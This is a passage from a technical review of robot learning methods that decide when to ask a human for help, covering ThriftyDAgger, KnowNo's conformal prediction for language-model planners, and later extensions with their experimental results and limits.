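The last column shows that under ThriftyDAgger's budget of 1 percent, the person was in control for 42 percent of the training steps, because the budget limits how often takeovers start but not how long they last. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdened the person less than SafeDAgger only if switching took longer than about ten actions. It burdened the person less than HG-DAgger only if switching took longer than about 61 actions, assuming that watching the robot adds no burden.

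The long takeovers also gave ThriftyDAgger more than twice as much new training data as HG-DAgger, which could explain part of its lead. On a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 52 of 100 runs and HG-DAgger in 56. In both tasks, the simulator paused until the person pressed a key, so they had plenty of time to respond, which they might not have in a car in traffic.

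The researchers also tested the methods on a real surgical robot, which had to thread a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs using only camera images. Without help after training, behaviour cloning succeeded in none of 15 runs, HG-DAgger in 10 and ThriftyDAgger in 12. The gap between the last two is too small to show which method learns better. With help, both interactive methods succeeded every time, with six takeovers each. The person performed 23 actions under ThriftyDAgger and 41 under HG-DAgger.

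For the user study, ten people aged 18 to 37 each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Under the robot-gated methods, they played a memory game with cards until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. If several robots asked for help, the robots waited in a queue. Under HG-DAgger, participants had no card game and watched all three robots. Each session lasted 350 steps.

| Method | Rings placed | Takeovers | Human actions | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time (steps) |
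|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots placed 80 percent more rings than with the next best method, and people found 58 percent more pairs than with LazyDAgger. Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger. They found keeping track of three robots cumbersome, and they felt that SafeDAgger kept asking for help in very similar situations.

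SafeDAgger's poor result partly reflects its settings. The researchers used a limit that marks about 20 percent of states as unsafe, following its original developers, while ThriftyDAgger had a budget of 1 percent. The study therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from better signals and how much from asking less often. The HG-DAgger result is more informative, because participants could take over whenever they liked and had nothing else to do. They still got fewer rings onto pegs than when they played cards and waited for ThriftyDAgger to ask for help.

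### Familiar failures and harmless novelty

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger as measuring uncertainty by the variance of actions and assuming that the expert should step in where uncertainty is high. That assumption worked well in Kelly and colleagues' driving task, where states very close to a parked car were dangerous and also rare in the data because careful drivers keep their distance.

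Disagreement between the networks is a less reliable warning when the task requires the robot to go near failure. To place the ring, the arm has to bring it up to the peg, and every successful demonstration includes that moment. The five networks may therefore agree closely on how to move, yet an error of a few millimetres can wedge the ring against the side. Menda and colleagues had already conceded that their method confuses safety with familiarity at such bottlenecks. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot bringing a fork close to a person's mouth, where the scene may be familiar but the robot has little room for error.

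The evidence that the risk score fixes this is weaker than the argument for it. When the robot worked alone, ThriftyDAgger's successes fell from 73 to 49 without the score. But removing the score also took risk out of the hand-back rule, and the person supplied only 936 new actions instead of 4,153, so the policy may have done worse because it had less data. With help available, it succeeded in 18 of 20 runs without the score and in all 20 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The novelty score seems to have mattered more for getting the robot to ask for help. Without it, the robot asked only 12 times in 20 runs and failed in eight of those runs.

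Novelty can also be harmless. If someone puts a patterned tablecloth under the metal and plastic bowls, reconstruction error will probably jump because the network never learned to rebuild that pattern. The distance in feature space may grow too, even if the robot can still move the bowl. An ensemble's variance would stay low if every copy had learned to ignore the surface under the bowls, but nothing forces them to learn this if all the demonstrations took place on the same white counter. Under ThriftyDAgger's rule, a high novelty score would trigger a false alarm even if the risk score were low. None of the ThriftyDAgger trials tested this case. In the simulated tasks, the policy received joint angles and object positions instead of images, so a change of background could not affect it.

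Setting the limits from a budget controls how often a robot asks for help, and Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the budget at night, when fewer operators are available. But under the same budget, a policy that fails in 1 run out of 100 and one that fails in 60 out of 100 will ask for help on roughly the same share of steps. Most of the first policy's requests will therefore be false alarms, while the second may fail many times without asking.

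## Language-model planners that ask when several plans remain plausible, 2023

The robots in the ThriftyDAgger trials each learned one task, so they never had to work out what a person wanted. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language must do so, and by 2022 researchers had begun using large language models for this. The model receives an instruction and a description of the scene and writes the next step in words, and a separate policy or program then moves the arm.

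*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, a planner that combined a language model's score for each of the robot's skills with a rating of whether the skill could work in the current scene. Its plans succeeded 84 percent of the time. The language model caused 65 percent of the errors, which amounts to about one failed plan in ten. In one long task, the model ended the plan too early.

Language models write wrong plans as fluently as correct ones, so a robot can't detect the errors from the wording. An instruction can also be ambiguous, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter.

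SayCan did not ask users to clarify ambiguous instructions. *Inner Monologue* (2022) describes a planner that received new feedback in its prompt as the robot worked and could ask a person for help when the model labelled itself uncertain. Ren and colleagues objected that such prompts must be written carefully to keep the robot from relying too much on help, and that neither approach lets the user choose a target success rate.

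KnowNo users set a target success rate, such as 85 percent, and the robot tries to reach it with as little help as possible. ThriftyDAgger users instead set how often the robot may ask, so they don't choose the success rate. Minimizing help matters because a robot that always asked could meet any target if the person always answered correctly.

*CLARA* (2023) estimates how uncertain a language model is about a command, then sorts the uncertain commands into ambiguous and infeasible ones and asks questions to clear up the ambiguous ones. For example, an order to fry an egg would be infeasible for an arm that can only move objects around a table. KnowNo doesn't sort commands this way, but it allows for the possibility that none of its plans is right.

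### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

To know when to ask, KnowNo needs a measure of the model's confidence in each possible plan. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each token a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying these gives a probability for a whole sentence:

p(sentence) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 given token 1) × …

The probability a language model gives a plan depends heavily on the length of the sentence describing it. If every word is one token with a probability of 0.9, "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" has seven words and a probability of 0.48. "Open the microwave and put the plastic bowl in it" has ten words and a probability of 0.35, although both describe the same plan. The model also spreads its probability over many such rewordings, so a sentence may have a low probability only because there are other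 ways to write it.

KnowNo avoids both problems by turning the plan into a multiple-choice question. An object detector first lists what is on the counter. The language model, prompted with a few worked examples, then writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the order and asks the model to pick the correct option by letter. Every answer is one token long, and the probabilities of the five letters serve as confidence scores.

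In one of Ren and colleagues' scenes, there is an apple and a dirty sponge on the counter. The user says that "it" is rotten and asks the robot to dispose of it. The model's scores were:

| Letter | Option | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Put the dirty sponge in the landfill bin | 0.20 |
| B | Put the apple in the compost bin | 0.56 |
| C | Put the apple in the landfill bin | 0.12 |
| D | Put the dirty sponge in the compost bin | 0.08 |
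| E | An option not listed here | 0.04 |

Ren and colleagues tested the multiple-choice format by comparing two versions of their method on a simulated tabletop task. The versions differed only in whether they used the letter scores or the probabilities of whole sentences. When instructions left the number of objects vague, the sentence version asked for help in every run and the letter version in 79 percent. When instructions used unusual names for objects, the sentence version asked in 32 percent of runs and the letter version in 18 percent. Correcting the sentence scores for length did not improve them, so length cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the multiple-choice format also gets more accurate confidence scores from the model.

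### Setting the cut-off by hand

Even when the model chooses among lettered options, a confidence of 0.56 does not mean that it is right 56 percent of the time. KnowNo therefore uses split conformal prediction, which takes any score, however poor, and finds a cut-off that keeps errors under a chosen rate. The method normally splits the data between training the model and calibrating it, but KnowNo's language model is already trained, so all the researchers' examples can go to calibration.

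Each calibration example consists of a scene, an instruction and the option that a person has marked as correct. The method has four steps:

1. For each of the N examples, calculate a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the permitted error rate, ε, and take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
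4. For a new instruction, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.

Suppose there are 19 examples and the user permits an error rate of 0.15. The position is 20 × 0.85 = 17, so q is the 17th smallest score. With invented scores, the sorted list might be:

0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.68, **0.72**, 0.81, 0.93

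The 17th is 0.72, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.28. In the apple scene only option B passes, so the robot puts the apple in the compost bin without asking.

For the metal and plastic bowls, the model gave 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.41 to putting the metal one in. It gave 0.08 and 0.03 to two options that threw a bowl away. Only the first two options pass the cut-off, so the language model turns them into a question for the robot to ask, "Which one, plastic or metal?", and the user's answer determines the plan. Ren and colleagues' own cut-off in this example was 0.21, which leads to the same question.

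The permitted error rate changes how readily the robot asks:

| Permitted error | Position | q | Keep options of at least | Apple scene | Bowl scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19th | 0.93 | 0.07 | 4 left, asks | 3 left, asks |
| 0.15 | 17th | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1 left, acts | 2 left, asks |
| 0.25 | 15th | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1 left, acts | 2 left, asks |
| 0.40 | 12th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 left, acts | 0 left, asks |

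In the last row, no option in the bowl scene passes. KnowNo acts alone only if exactly one option is left, so it asks a person here too. If a user permits an error of only 0.01, the method needs the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist, so it keeps every option and the robot always asks. It needs at least 99 examples to act alone sometimes at that error level.

### Why the correct option usually stays in

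The proof requires only that the 19 calibration examples and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely. Independent examples from the same source meet this condition.

The new case also has a score, 1 minus the confidence in its correct option, but the score is unknown until someone identifies that option. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is among the 17 smallest is 17 ÷ 20, or 0.85. In that event, it is no larger than q, the 17th smallest calibration score. A score of at most q means a confidence of at least 1 − q, so the correct option stays in the prediction set.

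The formula uses N + 1 because the new case counts as one of the 20. The probability that the set contains the correct option is called its coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that if no two scores are equal, coverage is at least 1 − ε and at most 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1). With 19 examples and ε = 0.15, coverage is between 85 and 90 percent.

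The argument holds even if the model is poor. If its confidence scores were random noise, the sets would contain randomly chosen options, and enough of them to include the correct one as often as required. The robot would still meet its target, but it would ask for help nearly every time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, therefore call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

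When the set contains the correct option, the robot can succeed at the task with a person's help. If that option is the only one in the set, the robot carries it out, and if there are several, the person picks it. If the correct option is "an option not listed here", the person tells the robot what to do. The plan can therefore fail only if the set omits the correct option, which happens in at most 15 percent of cases, provided the person answers correctly and new instructions resemble the calibration examples.

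Those 15 percent include two kinds of failure. If several wrong options are left, the robot asks, and the person sees that none is right and stops it. If only one option is left and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking, which is a silent failure. The method limits the total but not the share of each kind.

### Using one calibration set many times

The 85 percent is an average over new instructions and new calibration sets. In practice, developers collect one calibration set and use it for months. Because the cut-off depends on which examples are in that set, real coverage can be above or below 85 percent for as long as they use it.

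In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vladimir Vovk worked out how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Coverage follows a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are N + 1 − l and l, where N is the number of calibration examples, ε is the allowed error rate, and l is (N + 1)ε rounded down. With 19 examples and an error rate of 0.15, the parameters are 17 and 3. Coverage then averages 85 percent, but it falls below 75 percent for about one calibration set in nine.

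More calibration examples narrow the spread in real coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000, which typically gives a real coverage of between 88 and 92 percent for a target of 90 percent. Ren and colleagues used 400 and added a safety margin by lowering the error rate in the formula until 99 out of 100 possible calibration sets would reach the user's target. For a target of 85 percent, they calculate the cut-off as if the permitted error were about 11 percent, so they take the 357th smallest of the 400 scores instead of the 341st. This lowers the cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

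Collecting 400 examples and marking the correct options took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several. For the experiments, the researchers generated the scenes and instructions from lists they had written. In a home, they imagine the robot gathering examples by interacting with its user, who would say what they meant by each instruction.

### Plans with several steps

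A robot that sorts three toys makes three decisions, and each time its list of plausible options may omit the correct one. If each list had an 85 percent chance of including the correct option and the misses were independent, all three lists would include it in only 61 percent of runs. Developers could limit the error at each step to 5 percent, which keeps the total under 15 percent, but the cut-off for plausible options would then be very low and the robot would ask many needless questions.

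The steps of a task are not exchangeable, because what the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first. Later scenes therefore do not come from the same distribution as earlier ones.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating the whole run as a single example. For each calibration run, they keep only the model's lowest confidence in the correct option across all steps. If the confidences in a three-step run are 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60, they keep 0.35, and the run's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. They then find q from these scores as before.

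The robot cannot know the lowest of the three confidences until the run ends, but it can apply the same cut-off at each step, because the lowest is at or above the cut-off exactly when all three are. The 85 percent therefore applies to the run as a whole.

Calibration assumes that all earlier steps were right, but a real robot may have made a mistake and reached a scene that no calibration run included. This does not weaken the result, because a run counts as a failure from its first mistake, and the bound only has to cover that mistake.

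Some instructions have several right answers, such as a request for a soda when both Coke and Sprite are available. In these cases, KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option in which the model has the most confidence. When it asks for help in a task with several steps, it lists the options in order of confidence, and the person should choose the first acceptable one because the proof does not cover lower choices.

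### Tests against simpler ways of asking

The researchers compared KnowNo with five alternatives, all using Google's PaLM-2L language model:

- *Simple Set* adds options in order of confidence until their total exceeds the target. At a target of 85 percent in the apple scene, it would take 0.56, 0.20 and 0.12 and ask about three options where KnowNo acts.
- *Ensemble Set* works in the same way but runs the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counts how often it picks each letter.
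- *Prompt Set* asks the model to list the options that might be correct.
- *Binary* has the model propose one step and then label itself "Certain" or "Uncertain", as in *Inner Monologue*.
- *No Help* always carries out the option with the highest confidence.

The first comparison was in simulation, with a robot arm, three blocks and three bowls. The researchers wrote three sets of vague instructions. One set used odd names, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Another asked for "a few" blocks when the user wanted a particular number, and the third said "next to" when the user had one side in mind. They ran each method 200 times on each set, with a target of 85 percent.

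KnowNo came closest to the target success rate overall. The other methods missed it by more as the instructions became vaguer, and Prompt Set succeeded in only 35 percent of runs on the instructions about position. With 200 runs, a method with a true success rate of 85 percent could score about five points higher or lower by chance, so small differences between methods mean little. KnowNo asked for help in 18 percent of runs with odd names, 69 percent with vague positions and 79 percent with vague numbers.

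When the researchers varied the target success rate, KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set to reach the same rate, up to 24 percent less at some levels on the vaguest instructions. Binary, which asks the model whether it is certain, did well at some success rates, but its user cannot choose the rate, and the person who answers gets no list of options. Ensemble Set also did well when it asked rarely, but it needed 20 times the computation. In some scenes, the model never chose the correct letter in 20 tries, so the correct option had a confidence of zero and stayed excluded even at a higher target success rate.

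Ren and colleagues acknowledge that training the model to express its uncertainty might strengthen Prompt Set and Binary. They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3, but the model memorized the training examples instead of learning from them, even with thousands of them.

### Real robots, toy food and a kitchen

A real robot arm had to sort three toy foods at a time onto two plates, one for foods an imaginary user liked and one for foods they disliked. The prompt revealed only some of the preferences, so a robot that knew the user liked corn and disliked pretzels had to infer or ask about carrots and waffles. The target was to complete the whole task in 75 percent of runs, and each method had 50 runs.

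The kitchen test used a wheeled robot in front of a counter, with drawers, a microwave, a portable stove and bins for recycling, compost and landfill. Some instructions were clear ("Bring me a Coke"), some had several right answers, and some left out which drawer to use. Others were dangerous if the robot misread them, like the one about the two bowls. The target success rate was 85 percent. In both tests, the researchers chose Simple Set's target so that its planning success would match KnowNo's, to compare how much help each needed.

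| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Average options left | Runs with a help request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 92% |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 100% |
| Sorting | No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen | No Help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

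In the sorting task, asking for help nearly doubled the share of completed runs, from 38 to 74 percent. KnowNo asked for help at 58 percent of steps and Simple Set at 72 percent. The planning success rate of 76 percent was almost exactly on target, but with only 50 runs, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 63 to 86 percent.

The arm failed to pick up or place a toy only once in KnowNo's 50 runs, partly because the researchers had put clear tape on some toys, such as the donut, to give the suction gripper a smooth surface. In the kitchen, the movements succeeded about 86 percent of the time. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the movement, so although it chose the right plan in 87 percent of runs, it completed only 76 percent, well below the 85 percent the user had asked for.

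A third test, with two arms, used only ambiguous instructions. In one, a user asked for the mango and said they were next to the bin, but there was a bin at each end of the table and each arm could reach only one. With a target of 85 percent, the robot chose the right plan in 84 percent of cases and asked for help in 92 percent. In ten runs on the real arms, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

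### How much of the asking was necessary

The No Help results give a lower bound on KnowNo's false alarms, meaning questions in runs that would have succeeded without one. In 100 kitchen runs, the model's first choice would be right in about 62 and wrong in about 38, and KnowNo asked in 67. Even if it asked in all 38 runs in which the first choice was wrong, it also asked in at least 29 of the 62 in which it was right, a false-alarm rate of at least 47 percent. The same calculation for the sorting task gives false alarms in at least 33 of the 41 runs that would have succeeded without help, or 80 percent.

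Some of these questions were still worth asking. If the user says only "the drawer" and the model picks the right one of two, it was lucky, and asking would still have been sensible. A false-alarm rate does not distinguish lucky guesses from sound inferences. But the user has to answer either way, and judging by the figures, meeting the target with PaLM-2L appears to have meant asking in most runs.

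KnowNo has to ask for help more often when it uses a weaker language model. The researchers repeated the kitchen test with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, checking only the plans. The model tended to favour options D and E over A and B, whatever they contained. KnowNo still chose the right plan in 87 percent of cases, but it asked for help in 86 percent, compared with 67 percent for PaLM-2L. This is expected because conformal prediction makes up for poor scores with larger sets of options. An improved version of PaLM-2L, trained to follow instructions, performed about as well as the original but generally left fewer options.

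Ren and colleagues also prove that if the model's confidence scores were true probabilities, no other rule with the same coverage would leave fewer options on average than their cut-off. But a rule that leaves fewer options can still ask more questions. Suppose one rule leaves one option for the first instruction and five for the second, an average of three, while another leaves two for each. The second rule has the smaller average but asks twice, while the first asks once. The researchers list a version that minimizes the number of questions as future work.

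Ren and colleagues also publish a sample of kitchen scenes in which KnowNo acted without asking, and one shows how such a robot can fail silently. A Sprite, a bag of chips and a Coke were on the counter, and the user said, "Put the soda in the drawer." There were two sodas and two drawers, so four plans fitted the instruction. KnowNo kept only one, to put the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot did not ask. The user happened to want that plan. They attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards the top drawer, so a user who meant the middle drawer would have found the Coke in the wrong place.

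## What the conformal guarantee leaves out, and attempts to extend it, 2023 to 2026

When KnowNo put the Coke in the top drawer without asking, it happened to choose the drawer the user wanted. The guarantee would have held even if the choice had been wrong, because it limits how often the robot fails overall, not how often it fails without asking. The guarantee also requires that new instructions resemble the calibration examples, that the robot see and move correctly, and that the person give the right answer, and a home may not meet these conditions.

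### Runs in which the robot acts alone

KnowNo's guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases. A conditional guarantee would hold within a particular group of cases, such as ambiguous instructions or runs in which the robot does not ask for help. Users may care most about those runs, because nobody checks the plan before the robot carries it out.

The overall failure rate has two parts:

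P(failure) = P(asks) × P(failure | asks) + P(alone) × P(failure | alone)

The guarantee keeps the total at or below the permitted error, ε. In the worst case, every permitted failure happens when the robot acts alone, so the guarantee implies only that

P(failure | alone) ≤ ε ÷ P(alone)

In the toy-food test, where ε was 0.25, the robot asked for help in 92 percent of its 50 runs and acted alone in the other four. The limit on the failure rate in those four runs is 0.25 ÷ 0.08, or about 3.1, which rules out nothing because a failure rate can't exceed 1. All four could have failed and the robot would still have met its target, which allowed 12 failures in 50 runs. In the kitchen test, ε was 0.15 and the robot acted alone in a third of runs, so the guarantee allows up to 45 percent of those solo runs to fail.

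Ren and colleagues call their guarantee dataset-conditional, meaning conditional on the calibration set. Their safety margin protects users against an unlucky set of 400 calibration examples, but it does not make the guarantee hold within particular groups of new cases.

A user could choose a lower ε. If the robot acts without asking in a third of runs, keeping its failure rate in those runs below 10 percent would require an ε of 3.3 percent. But a lower ε makes the robot ask more often, so it acts alone in a smaller share of runs, and the limit on its failure rate in those runs rises again. Developers can also measure this failure rate directly. If the robot acts alone 59 times without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent. A robot that acts alone in 8 percent of runs would need about 740 runs to do so 59 times.

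*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) measured how often KnowNo was wrong when it was certain. The test used 200 written household scenes, many with hazards such as a plastic tray and a hot oven, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the planner. KnowNo's lists included the correct option in 84.5 percent of cases, close to the target of 85 percent. But when KnowNo was certain, it was wrong 35.3 percent of the time. These errors occurred in about 8 percent of all cases and made up roughly half of its failures. KnowNo also asked for help on 51.3 percent of the clear instructions.

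A better language model does not necessarily reduce failures. On the same cases, KnowNo asked for help 94 percent of the time with the older GPT-3.5 and 77.5 percent of the time with GPT-4 Turbo, but its success rate was 84.5 percent with both. When the robot asks less often, more of its failures can occur in cases where it does not ask.

### Reasoning from worked examples before choosing

Liang and colleagues tried to improve the model's judgement before calibration. Their method, introspective planning, starts with a library of 400 worked examples. For each example, the language model lists possible plans, a person marks the valid ones, and the model explains why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program adds the three examples with the most similar instructions to the prompt, and the model reasons in the same way about which plans are valid in the new scene.

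In the scene with the metal and plastic bowls, an example about trays and ovens can lead the model to rule out the metal bowl as unsafe, so the robot doesn't need to ask. If both bowls were microwave-safe, the same reasoning would rule out neither.

The researchers tested two ways to choose the valid options. In direct prediction, the model lists the options it predicts are valid. The conformal version applies a cut-off like KnowNo's to the model's confidence after the reasoning.

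They also scored the lists more strictly. KnowNo's measure would count it as a success if a robot answered a request for a soda with "Coke, Sprite or the apple?", but the last column of the table counts only lists that match the valid options exactly.

| Method | Wanted option on the list | Asked for help | Asked when the instruction was clear | Wrong when certain | List exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
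| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

The reasoning made the conformal version much better at telling clear instructions from ambiguous ones, but it was still wrong in about a fifth of the cases where it was certain. Direct prediction did better on almost every measure but has no guarantee. Liang and colleagues describe this gap as a trade-off between performance and assurance, and list closing it as future work.

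Direct prediction's low error rate depends heavily on the model. With GPT-3.5, it was wrong in 16.7 percent of the cases where it was certain, more than four times the rate with GPT-4 Turbo. The low rate may also depend on the worked examples, which covered the same kinds of instruction as the test. On 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions, direct prediction with GPT-4 Turbo included the wanted option in 92 percent of cases and KnowNo in 85 percent. With so few scenes, the difference could be due to chance.

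### Training a planner to leave fewer options

Another way to tighten the limit is to make the robot act alone more often without raising ε. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model, Gemma3-1B, to produce shorter lists of options. Ordinary training raises the model's confidence in the correct action. They added a penalty that applies mainly when the correct action is already above the cut-off and the strongest wrong one is too:

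penalty = confidence in the strongest wrong action − cut-off

Suppose the cut-off is 0.28, the correct action has a confidence of 0.44 and a wrong one has 0.41. The penalty is 0.13, and training lowers the wrong action's confidence. If the correct action were well below the cut-off, the penalty would be close to zero and training would focus on getting the answer right. The researchers recalculated the cut-off as the model changed.

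The model had to choose among six actions in a simulated grid world, described in text, to carry out orders such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". The target was to plan correctly in 95 percent of missions. With ordinary training, the model asked for help at 12.7 percent of steps and completed 41.2 percent of missions without asking. With the penalty, it asked at 9.7 percent of steps and completed 49.8 percent of missions without asking. Since the target allows 5 percent of all missions to fail, the limit on failures among missions the robot handles alone falls from about 12 to 10 percent. Both models planned correctly in 98.7 percent of missions.

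The orders in this test specify which ball and which key, so most questions would have been unnecessary. The same training could do harm where the instruction is ambiguous. If most users in the training data wanted the plastic bowl, the penalty would teach the model to stop asking, even when a user wanted another one.

### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

Suppose a developer calibrates a robot in one kitchen with a cut-off of 0.28, and the robot then moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar appliances. If the model's confidence in the correct option is now below 0.28 in 40 percent of cases, the list includes that option only 60 percent of the time. KnowNo's calculation would not reveal the change, because the cut-off stays the same.

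Wang and colleagues moved their trained planner to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and kept the same cut-off. In 80 missions, it planned correctly 98.1 percent of the time and asked for help at 6 percent of steps, compared with 11.7 percent for a planner with ordinary training. This is a good result, but no theorem guaranteed it. The new grid had 15 cells instead of 36, so its missions were probably shorter and easier. The planner with ordinary training also completed more missions without help on the new grid than on the original one.

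Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, recalibrate while the robot works. Their method, ConformalDAgger, extends the DAgger family of training methods to a robot whose person changes how they want a task done. It puts an interval around each movement the policy proposes, such as 10 millimetres plus or minus q. When the person supplies their own movement, the robot checks whether it falls inside the interval and adjusts the width:

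new q = q + (γ ÷ p) × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the person's movement fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the permitted share of misses, γ is a step size, and p is the probability that the robot would see the person's movement at that moment. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 millimetre and p = 0.2, a miss widens the interval by 4.5 millimetres on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.5. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the width settles where about one movement in ten falls outside. Dividing by p makes up for the moments when the robot did not see the person's movement.

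The robot asks for help when the interval becomes wider than a hand-tuned limit. In simulation, an arm carried a cup to a person's preferred spot. When the person's preference changed to another spot, the share of steps on which they gave feedback rose from about 20 to 60 percent under ConformalDAgger, and to about 30 percent under EnsembleDAgger. A change in preference does not make a state unfamiliar, so an ensemble is unlikely to react to it. When the researchers changed the arm's starting position instead, ConformalDAgger had no clear advantage.

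The formula's guarantee holds even when new cases don't resemble old ones, but it is weaker than KnowNo's. It covers only the average share of misses over a long period, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot runs are finite. In the simulation, the share of misses reached 40 percent just after the switch, then settled at about 20 percent.

ConformalDAgger also learns of a change only from the person's movements. In simulation, the person stepped in at random on a fifth of steps. In a test with a real arm wiping a whiteboard, the software prompted the operator to step in at the same rate. Without these interventions, a robot with a narrow interval would not ask for help, so it would not receive the correction that would make it widen the interval.

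### What the robot cannot see or do

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that its list of objects on the counter is complete and that the arm can carry out the plan. Suppose the list is right 95 percent of the time, the chosen plan is right 85 percent of the time, and the movement succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the robot completes about 73 percent of tasks. To complete 85 percent, the planner would have to be right 99.4 percent of the time, which would mean asking for help almost constantly.

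Ren and colleagues hope to include errors of vision and movement in the calibration. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) describes a planner that does part of this. It applies conformal prediction to what the model sees and measures uncertainty about the plan separately, so each kind of uncertainty can have its own remedy. One remedy is active sensing, in which the robot gathers more information about the scene. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether a bowl is metal or plastic could look again from another angle before asking the user. Another remedy is automated refinement of the model. In tests on real and simulated robots, the approach led to higher success rates and less variable performance.

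Looking again helps a robot only if the camera can capture the information it needs. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, made a simulated arm drop objects by weakening its grip, making the object heavier or making the surface slippery. They then trained classifiers to identify the cause. The best classifier using camera images was right about 55 percent of the time, while one using force readings from the wrist and gripper was right 99 percent of the time. Pathak and Krishna point out that the camera was bound to do worse because the simulator's images do not show weight or friction. A camera might do better in a real kitchen, where a heavy object may also look heavy.

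The researchers gave the same failures to six openly available vision-language models. From images, none identified the cause more accurately than always guessing the most common one, which would be right 40 percent of the time. When the researchers supplied the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six did better, with 46 to 54 percent correct. A robot that reads its force sensor may therefore avoid a help request that a robot relying on its camera would have to make.

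### Answers that are wrong or vague

The person's answer enters KnowNo's proof as if it were always right, and Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. If every wrong answer spoils a run, the guaranteed success rate becomes

1 − ε − P(asks) × P(wrong answer | asks)

In the kitchen test, the robot asked for help in 67 percent of runs. If one in ten of the human's answers had been wrong, the guaranteed success rate would have dropped from 85 to about 78 percent. Lowering ε makes the robot ask more often, which exposes it to more of these errors, so the guarantee improves less than it seems to.

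To simulate an imperfect person, Pathak and Krishna scripted a helper who knew why the arm had failed but named the right cause only 80 percent of the time. The helper gave a vague reply such as "hard to say from here" 15 percent of the time and named a wrong cause 5 percent of the time. They set the penalty at 1 for a correct repair, 10 more for a wrong one, and 3 for a question. With these figures, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis has less than a 59 percent chance of being right.

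The same calculation gives 70 percent for a helper who is always right. If the helper were right 50 percent of the time, vague 15 percent and wrong 35 percent, the figure would be 24 percent. The less reliable the helper, the more often the robot should rely on its own judgement, even when that judgement is poor.

Four of the models asked enough questions to measure the effect. When they asked, their diagnoses were right 70 to 81 percent of the time, close to the helper's own reliability. But the helper had named the cause in nearly the same words as the robot's list of options. When the replies sounded more like ordinary speech, accuracy fell from 79 to 54 percent for one model and from 77 to 48 percent for another, while the others stayed about as accurate. In one case, the helper replied that only half of the object was visible, and a model took this to mean that the user had called the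 object by the wrong name. KnowNo's lettered options avoid part of this problem because the person chooses from the robot's list.

### Unclear instructions and missing abilities

A KnowNo list with several options can mean that the instruction was ambiguous or that the model lacked the knowledge to choose an action. Suppose a user asks the robot to bake bread, and its list includes both a glass tray and a plastic one. If the model lacks the knowledge that plastic melts, the question "Glass or plastic?" leaves the choice to a user who may assume that either tray is safe. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish kinds of uncertainty either, and warn that this could lead to unsafe behaviour.

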